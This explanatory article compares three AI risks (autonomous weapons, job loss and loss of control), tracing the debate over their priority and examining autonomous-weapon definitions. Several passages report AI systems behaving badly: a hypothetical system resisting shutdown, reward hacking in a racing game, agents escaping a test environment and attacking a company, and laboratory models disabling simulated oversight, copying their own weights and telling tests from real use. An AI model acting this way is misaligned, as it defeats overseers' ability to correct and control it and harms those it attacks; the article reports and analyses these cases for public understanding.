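# Autonomous weapons, job loss and loss of control over AI: how the risks compare and how priorities among them are argued

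## Three AI risks and the dispute over which comes first

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing a computer program. Three of its risks recur in arguments among researchers, campaigners and governments about what to deal with first: autonomous weapons, job loss, and loss of control over AI systems. Many writers hold that weapons and job loss are already here while loss of control is speculation. Others answer that loss of control should come first because it could end in human extinction. The argument is more than a decade old, and in September 2026 one researcher's resignation brought it to over 100 million people.

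### The three risks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet pre-defined criteria. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person makes every targeting decision.

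Displacement happens when machines take over tasks that employers used to pay people to do, such as when a firm's chatbot answers enquiries that its call centre used to handle. Whether the call centre staff end up unemployed depends on whether that firm or another employer has other work for them.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. As an example, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, says in The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* that a system pursuing a goal may conclude that it must not let anyone turn it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. It would then be in conflict with anyone who tried to turn it off. The worst versions of loss of control are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power to shape its future.

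### Models, agents and misalignment

An AI model is a program that developers train rather than write line by line. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the program's outputs fit a set of examples or score well on set tasks. The developers choose the examples and the scoring but do not specify the resulting behaviour. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT take in text and produce text. A model on its own does nothing until someone gives it an input.

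An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a task without a person approving each one. For example, an agent asked why a program crashes opens the files, changes them, runs the program and tries again if it still crashes, while a chatbot just writes advice. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, when journalists write that an agent has "gone rogue", they mean that it acted beyond the task it was given.

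Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives a standard example from a computer racing game. Developers trained a system to collect as many points as possible, assuming that a high score meant winning the race. The system learned to go in circles collecting points without winning. The training rewarded points rather than winning, which explains the behavior without assuming that the system had malice or a will of its own.

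A misaligned system can still be under human control. The developers of the racing system, for example, could switch it off and train another. Misuse is a separate problem in which a person sets out to do harm and the AI system does as it is told, so an autonomous weapon that kills exactly the people its commander wanted dead is not misaligned.

### From the weapons letter to the extinction statement

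People have feared losing control of machines since the first computers. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, according to The Korea Times. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, with Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, warned of superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a computer system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Brookings quotes their view that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

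Many people thought this silly. The AI researcher Andrew Ng reportedly compared it in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave a mock "Luddite award" to a loose group of alarmists that included Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. According to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*, the journal *Nature*'s editors then defended the two men and their "legitimate concerns". The journal took a very different position in 2023.

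Meanwhile, many of the people who worried about superintelligence were campaigning against autonomous weapons. On 28 July 2015, Russell and Toby Walsh announced the weapons letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others had signed it, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). The signatories feared an arms race. They argued that because such weapons need no rare or costly raw materials, every significant military power would soon mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would get them next. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Human control is meaningful when a person has enough understanding and judgement to foresee, limit and answer for what the weapon does.

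The signatories show how far the two causes overlapped. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, lists among them two of the centre's founders, Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, and its advisers Hawking, Musk and Russell. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), which already wanted a ban, welcomed the letter and noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed it. None of these signatories seems to have felt obliged to choose between the two causes.

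The choice among these risks became an issue in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, which asked laboratories to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, resigned from Google and began speaking publicly about the dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied to him on 15 May that people should notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and deal with today's problems.

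Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies. It gives no probability, date or remedy. The organisers kept it short to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hassabis and Russell had now put their names to both causes. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In the same release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate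 risks, and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence "as we grapple with" them.

### The replies of 2023

The first substantial objection appeared the same day on the website of fast.ai, an AI teaching and research group. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require an unpredictable scientific advance. Existing systems, they argued, were already doing concentrated harm, which people could start reducing at once. They concluded that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent". They still wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation, as long as these did not dominate it.

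Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, philosophers with fellowships at the Center for AI Safety, raised a milder objection in The Boston Globe. They agreed with the statement but disliked how some people were using the idea behind it. They wrote that AI was already allowing warfare to be automated and that low-skill workers were vulnerable to losing their jobs to it. They singled out Hinton's reply to a CNN interviewer who had asked why he kept quiet in 2020 when, in their account, Google fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team and had raised concerns about present harms. Hinton answered that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. Harding and Kirk-Giannini thought such comparisons should stop. They considered the study of present and future AI systems a single field, though others treated it as two.

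Around the end of June, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) quoted and objected to it in *Nature and the Machines*. Price is the CSER founder who had signed the weapons letter, and Matthew Connelly was CSER's director by then. They found it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also thought the editors should not have dismissed as "fearmongering" a danger that some of the field's leading scientists took seriously, when the editors had no comparable body of expertise on the other side.

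### Hinton's banquet speech

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, soon framed the risks differently. In his *Banquet speech* in Stockholm on 10 December, Hinton (2024) sorts them by time. His short-term risks include divisive echo chambers, mass surveillance by authoritarian governments and phishing by criminals, which he says are already happening. He adds terrible new viruses and lethal weapons "that decide by themselves who to kill or maim" as risks "in the near future". He says all of these need urgent and forceful attention from governments and international organisations.

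He then turns to the "longer term existential threat" from digital beings more intelligent than people. He says that nobody knows whether humans can stay in control, and that research on preventing such beings from wanting to take control is also urgent. The speech therefore orders the risks by when they arise but does not rank them by importance, which differs from the CNN remark of the year before. He refers to job loss only indirectly, when he hopes that people will share the gains from higher productivity equally.

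### September 2026

Policymakers moved away from the subject of extinction at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Brookings reported the shift with approval that July and advised spending most time and money on more urgent harms, partly because it saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research. That premise has held up poorly. When Amodei called for a slowdown fourteen months later, one of his two main reasons was the growing use of AI systems to build their own successors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

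His other reason was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times reports that later that month more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition calling for some mechanism to slow development.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and announced his departure on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, a charge sceptics have long made against such warnings,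 and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its alignment methods hold up, replied that Coxon was right about the belief. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that he fears superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. His figure is a personal judgement, and The Korea Times points out that no widely accepted estimate exists.

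Four days after Coxon's posts, his former chief executive partly agreed with him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can catch up, though he does not ask for a halt. The serious risks he lists include loss of control, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, but not autonomous weapons. Altman said he agreed with Amodei. Donald Trump dismissed the idea of new guardrails, and Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to pause advanced AI development.

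Articles on the other side followed. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* states its thesis in its title, and its main example is the Israeli army's use of AI to select targets in Gaza.

### The camps

Coxon and Hubinger put the danger of extinction at or near the top, as does the Center for AI Safety. Lazar and colleagues, Mittelstadt and Wachter, and *The Nation* put present harms first. Many others decline to rank the two, including Harding, Kirk-Giannini, Price and Connelly. So do Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers on AI safety, who argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*TIME*, August 2023) that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction.

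Other critics, who have little else in common, doubt the motives behind the warnings. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suits it. The radical writer Richard Seymour regards exaggerated talk of the AI threat as corporate hype.

Writers mean different things by "present harms". Lazar and colleagues mention inequality and the loss of freedom, but not weapons or jobs. The critics in New Humanist complain that talk of doomsday distracts from job losses and environmental damage. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* lists military misuse and an economic system unfit for a world full of AI. Writers also disagree about whether autonomous weapons are a present problem. The Nation writes that the killer robots "are already here", while Hinton, in Stockholm, had placed weapons that choose their own victims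 in the near future.

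## What "near-term" and "speculative" mean

Some people call autonomous weapons and job loss "near-term" risks and loss of control a "speculative" one. "Near-term" describes when a risk might occur, and "speculative" describes how weak the evidence for it is, so a risk can be both or neither. An asteroid on course to hit the Earth in a thousand years would be a distant risk with little speculation in it, while a bank failure rumoured for tomorrow would be both near-term and speculative.

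Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found similar mismatches in writing on AI ethics. One guide to working in AI policy, for example, defines near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by the state of the technology, as those that arise only, or far more, once AI is much more advanced.

### Four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the two labels combine four separate choices about what to work on:

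- Capabilities: whether to focus on current AI systems or on much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to focus on immediate effects on society or on possible effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to focus on effects that are relatively certain and well understood or on more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to consider effects of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

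Each of these is a scale, and a topic can sit anywhere along it. The scales are partly linked, since someone who looks for very large effects may have to accept more speculative questions, but a topic's position on one scale often doesn't match its position on another. For example, software in use today could treat some groups unfairly in ways that entrench inequality for a very long time, which would be a long-term impact of a current capability. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems can make other existential risks worse. Extreme outcomes could also come soon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asked how likely various AI risks were to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030.

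Atoosa Kasirzadeh notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that people usually distinguish existential risks from social ones by how widely and how severely they would affect people. This distinction does not specify when either kind of harm would occur.

Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two-way split is harmful, partly because it hides differences within each camp. One researcher may study current AI because she thinks people alive today have the strongest claim on her help, another because he thinks advanced AI is too hard to predict, and a third because she thinks today's problems are as serious as any future ones. New evidence about the speed of AI progress might change the second researcher's mind but need not affect the first. They think the split may also have led researchers to neglect effects that fall between the immediate and the very distant, such as changes to a sector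 of the economy over the next five or ten years.

The split also leads people to argue past each other. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Bostrom's warning about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. They read Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars similarly, as doubt that anyone can do productive work on advanced AI yet. Someone could share that doubt while believing the danger is large.

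The phrase "near-term" has drawn complaints too. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), it is inaccurate for problems such as discrimination and inequality, which will persist for the foreseeable future, and it can belittle the people who work on them by implying that they are short-sighted.

### Harms and risks

A risk is a harm that may happen, rather than one that already has. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar distinction for people who record what goes wrong with AI. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards".

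The line matters because writers often set "present harms" against "future risks" as if a government had to choose between them. Suppose a translator lost her job to software last year. A government can compensate her or help her retrain, and she has a claim to that help which a person who might lose a job in 2035 does not yet have. But if the government wants to stop other translators from losing their jobs, it is dealing with a risk, just as it would be if it tried to prevent a loss of control over AI. The risk to translators is easier to estimate because there are past cases to study.

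### Three grades of evidence

A claim about a risk can rest on observation, on extrapolation from a trend, or on an argument. Estimates of how often very large asteroids will hit Earth combine the first two. Nobody has directly observed such an impact, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts these estimates with forecasts of human extinction from AI, for which there are no past cases to count and no reliable model connecting small failures of AI systems to large ones.

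Without observations or a trend, people have to reason from premises, as Bengio does when he argues that an AI system would resist being turned off. His argument assumes that the system pursues a goal persistently, can work out how being turned off would affect that goal, and can act to prevent it. The argument is no stronger than its weakest assumption. But researchers can test some of these assumptions in a laboratory, so an argument may gain or lose support long before anyone observes the event it predicts.

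Bengio and colleagues report robust empirical evidence for cyberattacks and harms from AI-generated media, but say the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, likewise finds little empirical evidence for judging catastrophic risks, so experts rely on their best guesses. People also disagree about how much evidence to require before acting. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses the reasons speakers give for their views on AI risk, traces part of the disagreement to "different evidentiary standards".

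### The three risks on a grid

The table below applies these distinctions to autonomous weapons, job loss and loss of control. Under certainty, it separates the harm people have already observed from the evidence that something much worse will follow.

| Risk | Capabilities | Impacts | Harm so far | Evidence for much worse | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Mostly current, because finding and hitting a target does not take general intelligence | Immediate for the people attacked; an arms race could last decades | Weapons that select their own targets are in service, though observers dispute who chose the target in some attacks | Extrapolation from existing weapons to larger numbers, plus argument about motives and defences | From one death to the population of a city |
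| Job loss | Current for tasks such as translation; much broader for mass unemployment | Immediate for a worker who loses a job; possibly lasting for a generation that cannot get started | Less demand for some freelance work and for young workers in some occupations | Mostly argument, because studies of total employment have found no effect to extrapolate | From one job to most paid work |
| Loss of control | Current for a brief escape; more advanced for a takeover, which people would try to stop | Short if people regain control; permanent if they cannot | Agents have left a test environment and attacked a company | Extrapolation for what systems will be able to do; argument and laboratory studies for what they would do with it | From one intrusion to human extinction |

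Autonomous weapons fit the label "near-term" best, because even their large forms require little new technology. But no row fits either label in every column, because each risk's name covers events of very different sizes.

### Small and large forms

An attack by autonomous weapons could involve one drone or a swarm that kills most people in a city. The single drone needs only sensors, software that recognises a target and something to hit it with. For decades, navies have had guns that, once switched on, detect and fire at incoming missiles by themselves. It is harder to prove that a drone chose a human victim without anyone's approval, because wreckage rarely shows whether a person or the software made the decision. But such an attack could happen without a scientific breakthrough.

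The destruction of a city by a drone swarm is conjecture. It is partly an extrapolation, because an attacker would need many copies of a drone that one attacker can already build. The rest is argument that someone would want to destroy a city and manage to launch the drones together, and that the defenders would fail to stop them. People who call autonomous weapons a present danger usually mean the single drone.

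Job loss has the same structure. Bengio and colleagues report several studies in which employment fell among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Even if that gap keeps widening, it does not follow that unemployment will reach 20 per cent in 2035, because the gap can widen while total employment stays the same. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment.

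A forecaster who predicts 20 per cent therefore has to argue for that figure. Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about, among other things, whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether enough new kinds of work will appear. Anyone predicting a date must also make an assumption about how fast firms will adopt the technology. The prediction could be right, but calling job loss "already visible" does not make it an observation.

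A small-scale loss of control occurs when an agent leaves its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. That incident was a harm rather than a hazard because the agents then attacked another company. It was not a full loss of control, since people could still regain control. A permanent takeover would need systems that can act over long periods, avoid detection and defeat attempts to stop them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time could not do this.

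They also reported that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate. This trend doesn't show that agents would use their abilities against people, or that people would give them the access they needed to do so. In laboratory studies, models have disabled simulated oversight, and at least one copied what it was told were its own code and weights to a new server. These experiments make the argument that AI could take over less abstract, but Bengio and colleagues find the evidence insufficient to tell whether such behaviour would lead to a loss of control.

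All three risks therefore have a small form that people have observed, or can build with existing technology, and a large form that nobody has observed. Comparing the small form of one risk with the large form of another makes the first look better documented. Job loss looks real and loss of control looks fanciful if someone compares a hiring gap with human extinction, but the impression reverses if they compare an AI agent's attack on a company with 20 per cent unemployment in 2035.

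### Precedent and the word "speculative"

A defender of the labels can accept all this and still argue that the large-scale forms of these risks are not equally speculative. People have destroyed cities before, and about a quarter of American workers were unemployed at the worst of the Great Depression, but nobody has lost control of the world to a machine. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes this view when it classes misaligned superintelligence as "hypothetical", with no observed cases.

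The most careful version comes from Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the 2023 fast.ai reply, and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology*. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements resolved whether it was on course to hit. They contrast this with nuclear war, whose probability depends on a future that is still open, so no measurement can settle it. By this test they consider catastrophic misalignment "by far" the most speculative risk they discuss. They group massive job losses in particular occupations with the disruptions caused by earlier technologies, such as those of the Industrial Revolution.

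The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* replies that the distinction is incoherent. Someone with complete foreknowledge would give both nuclear war and an AI catastrophe a probability of either 0 or 100 per cent, and everyone else has to judge with incomplete information. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is the harder case, but considers the difference one of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position in their earlier essay on unreliable probabilities, where they describe the lack of comparable past events as "a matter of degree, not kind".

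The AI Futures Project's second objection is that setting speculative risks aside can be disastrous. It recalls the debate in early March 2020 between people who extrapolated the spread of Covid-19, and turned out to be right, and people who thought a global pandemic required too many unproven assumptions. The example is good evidence against ignoring a trend, but it only partly supports the warnings about AI. The rising infections in 2020 were themselves the harm people feared, whereas it takes further argument to show that rising AI capabilities would lead to a takeover.

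Precedent does separate the large forms of these risks, but less cleanly than the labels "near-term" and "speculative" suggest. The Depression shows that an economy can reach very high unemployment, but not that AI will cause it. Research might also settle whether AI will leave people enough paid work, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, a forecast of 20 per cent unemployment from AI looks at least partly speculative. A takeover has no precedent for either the outcome or the cause, which is a reason to trust estimates of it less.

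Calling a risk speculative is not a reason to treat it as small. When the threat from the asteroid YR4 was speculative, astronomers kept measuring until they knew whether it was real. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund research on AI risks and monitor failures, though they oppose using speculative risks to justify restricting who may have powerful AI.

Waiting for evidence works only if the evidence arrives in time to act on it. Mass unemployment would probably show up in monthly statistics while governments could still respond. A dangerous AI system might give less warning. Models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. The fact that neither harm has been observed on a large scale is therefore less reassuring about loss of control than about jobs, although missing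 evidence isn't proof of danger either.

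## What counts as an autonomous weapon

A weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. How advanced it is doesn't matter, so a naval gun from the 1980s can qualify when a new military drone does not.

Governments have not agreed on a single definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2025). The main official definitions are similar, but their small differences matter in borderline cases.

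### The official wordings

In Directive 3000.09, published in 2012, the US Department of Defense defined autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* calls the 2012 wording the most common definition.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, uses nearly the same test. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), the ICRC's definition refers to applying force to targets, while the American one refers to engaging them.

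The newest description of these weapons comes from UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other arms. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group adopted a report that describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". Under this description, the engagement must result in loss of life and occur without intervention by a human operating the system. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the wording a mixed success because it leaves key questions open.

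The American and Red Cross definitions would cover a weapon that could only disable vehicles, but the UN wording seems not to, because it mentions loss of life. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said before the adoption that he understood the word "capable" to apply to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. On that reading, a weapon that could kill still counts when soldiers use it only against empty buildings. He added that the group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function, but had not adopted them.

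The UN wording also adds the verb "identify". A draft from November 2024 said "identify and/or select", so either verb was enough, but the adopted text lists both. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that a few participants in a January consultation objected to the verb because they worried it would narrow the definition. A state might argue, for example, that its weapon identifies nothing because people have already specified what a target looks like.

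In den Bosch's statement addresses part of that worry. If the officers planning an attack pick out a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, they have made the choice. If they name only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack, the system still counts as autonomous.

Sari's main concern is the phrase about components "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which in his view left out equipment that a weapon could do without. For example, a weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch told the group that the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire. The "weapon system" could then be a different set of machines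 from one attack to the next. States might also have to review the legality of sensors and software that are not weapons, because they could feed information to one.

### From detection to strike

Every attack goes through roughly the same steps. A sensor detects an object, and a person or a program identifies it, for instance as a tank. One of them then selects that tank, rather than another, to attack, and the weapon engages it. An autonomous weapon identifies objects by comparing its sensor readings with a target profile, a stored description of what counts as a target. The profile may specify heat, shape, speed or movement.

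A human can be involved at several points in this sequence. With what military writers call a human "in the loop", the weapon selects a target, then waits for a person to approve the attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", a person activates the weapon and has no further part in the attack. Outlook India notes that these are not universally agreed legal categories.

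A weapon falls outside the definition only if it needs a person's approval to fire. If a supervisor can only veto the firing, the weapon still counts, because it will fire without further intervention unless the supervisor stops it. A veto is also useful only if the supervisor has time to use it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres to a ship in ten seconds, and in that time the supervisor of the ship's gun would have to notice a mistake, understand it and react.

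The approval has to come from a person. Sari (2026) notes in a separate working paper that Directive 3000.09 defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. A weapon would therefore still be autonomous if a second computer approved its targets.

### Five hard cases

An anti-personnel landmine explodes when someone steps on it, long after the soldier who laid it has gone. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls it an autonomous weapon in that sense in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*. If "selecting" a target means matching a sensor reading to a profile, then a mine selects anything heavy enough to press the plate, which is a very crude profile. On that reading, the mine qualifies under the American and Red Cross wordings. It fits the UN wording less well, because a device that cannot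 tell a soldier from a child hardly identifies its target. Whether a mine counts as an autonomous weapon makes little practical difference, since the CCW already has a protocol on mines.

A ship's automatic close-in gun qualifies more clearly. Once the crew switches it on, it detects an incoming missile by radar, tracks it and fires. It meets the definition because it does this "without further intervention", even though the crew can switch it off. The gun is meant to destroy missiles, which have nobody on board, but under In den Bosch's reading its purpose is irrelevant as long as it can kill, for example by shooting down a crewed aircraft.

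A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Some, such as Israel's Harpy, home in on enemy radar signals. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of signal, but they may not know which radar it will hit, or whether any radar in the area will be switched on. Used this way, it counts as an autonomous weapon because it selects the target from a class that people have set. If its users instead sent it against one radar they had already located and chosen, they would have selected the target, and the munition would only carry out the attack. A definition based on capability covers both uses, because the same weapon could do either.

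Suppose a pilot steers a drone by video towards a truck and marks the truck on the screen. Jamming then cuts the signal, and software keeps the drone pointed at the truck for the last few hundred metres. This drone doesn't qualify as an autonomous weapon, because the pilot selected the truck and the software only completed the engagement. It would qualify if the software could lose the truck and pick another vehicle in its place. Investigators think a Russian drone had at least that much autonomy in July 2026, when operators reportedly directed it to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and its software chose what to hit there.

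The last case is a program that recommends targets to an officer, who approves each one within seconds. This is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. It is not an autonomous weapon under any of the three wordings, because the officer's approval is a human intervention between selection and attack. None of the wordings sets a minimum time for that approval or requires the officer to check anything. De Roucy-Rochegonde asks what supervision would ensure that an operator uses real judgement instead of providing "a rubber stamp". In the same article, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy calls the scope of the UN talks "very narrow", since armies increasingly use AI to generate targets.

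Sari's point about networks partly helps to classify the program. It might count as one component of an autonomous weapon system if it sent its recommendations straight to a weapon that could act on them without approval, but it does not count when an officer has to approve them first.

### What AI changes

A weapon can be autonomous without AI. The landmine needs only a pressure plate, and the naval gun can follow fixed rules about speed and direction that an engineer wrote. A weapon can also use AI without being autonomous. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a computer vision system that draws its human operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them by itself.

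AI widens the range of targets a weapon can recognise. It is easy to write a rule that detects a fast object flying towards a ship, but very hard to write one that picks out a military truck among civilian ones. Developers can instead train a program on thousands of pictures of trucks. The weapon can then work on land, among civilians, against targets that can't be identified by their speed or radar signals. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists more complex target recognition, greater mobility and swarms of cooperating systems among the developments that have raised new legal and ethical concerns.

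The drawback is that the weapon's behaviour becomes harder to predict. Anyone who reads the gun's rules can work out what will set it off, but no one wrote down what a trained program looks for. It may have learned to rely on a feature common in the training pictures, such as a type of camouflage netting, and then mistake a tractor for a target when a farmer covers it with similar netting. Testing finds some of these errors but cannot cover everything the weapon might meet in a war.

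A weapon that kept learning after launch would be even harder to predict, since it might no longer behave as it did in testing. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, says that a system should not be able to change its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. According to Acheson, some participants in the January consultation were uneasy about the word "significantly".

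### Human control as a matter of degree

A weapon either meets the definition or does not, but its users can have more or less control over it. PAX explains that older defensive systems are relatively easy to control because the user is on the spot, understands the surroundings and can switch the system off when something changes. The targets are munitions in the sky, so the user also has a good idea of what might trigger the weapon. A user who left the same system running in a harbour beside an airport would have much less control.

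Meaningful human control requires that a person be able to foresee, limit and answer for a weapon's effects, and the December draft shows what this could take in practice. Under the draft, states would limit the types of target a system may attack, how long it operates, over what area, and how many attacks it can make by itself. They would also provide a way to deactivate the system in time and train operators to understand what it can and cannot do. A munition that searches one square kilometre of desert for ten minutes leaves its user with far more control than one that searches a whole province for six hours, even though both are autonomous.

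People sometimes have more control over an autonomous weapon than over strikes they approve themselves. An officer who activates an autonomous naval gun on an empty sea can foresee what it will do better than an officer who approves forty recommended targets an hour can foresee the result of each strike. The system that recommends the targets is not an autonomous weapon, but people who care mainly about control have reason to regulate such decision-support systems too. The best reply is that the second officer can at least refuse a target or ask for more time, whereas nobody can refuse an attack that a weapon makes by itself. Regulating autonomous weapons protects that opportunity but does not ensure that officers use it.

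Governments have chosen wording that leaves them different amounts of discretion. The United States refers to "appropriate levels" of human judgement. France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits what it calls partially autonomous ones under a commander's "appropriate control", which varies with the system and the situation. Drafts of the UN text referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch described the adopted version as requiring control and human judgement to ensure that states comply with the law.

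States read even that requirement differently. Turkey put on record that the requirement does not mean constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to decide for itself what form control should take. The United States sought flexibility on human judgement during the final talks, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The article also quotes Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots as saying the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

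### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

Because control varies so much, many governments and campaigners favour a two-tier approach to autonomous weapons rather than banning or permitting them all. Switzerland summarised this approach for the expert group as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The dispute is over which weapons to prohibit.

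The December draft's first tier covers weapons that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law. This law governs armed conflict and requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. The draft prohibits systems that are inherently indiscriminate or that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, as well as the use of any system whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. All other autonomous weapons fall into the second tier, under the limits on targets, time and area described above.

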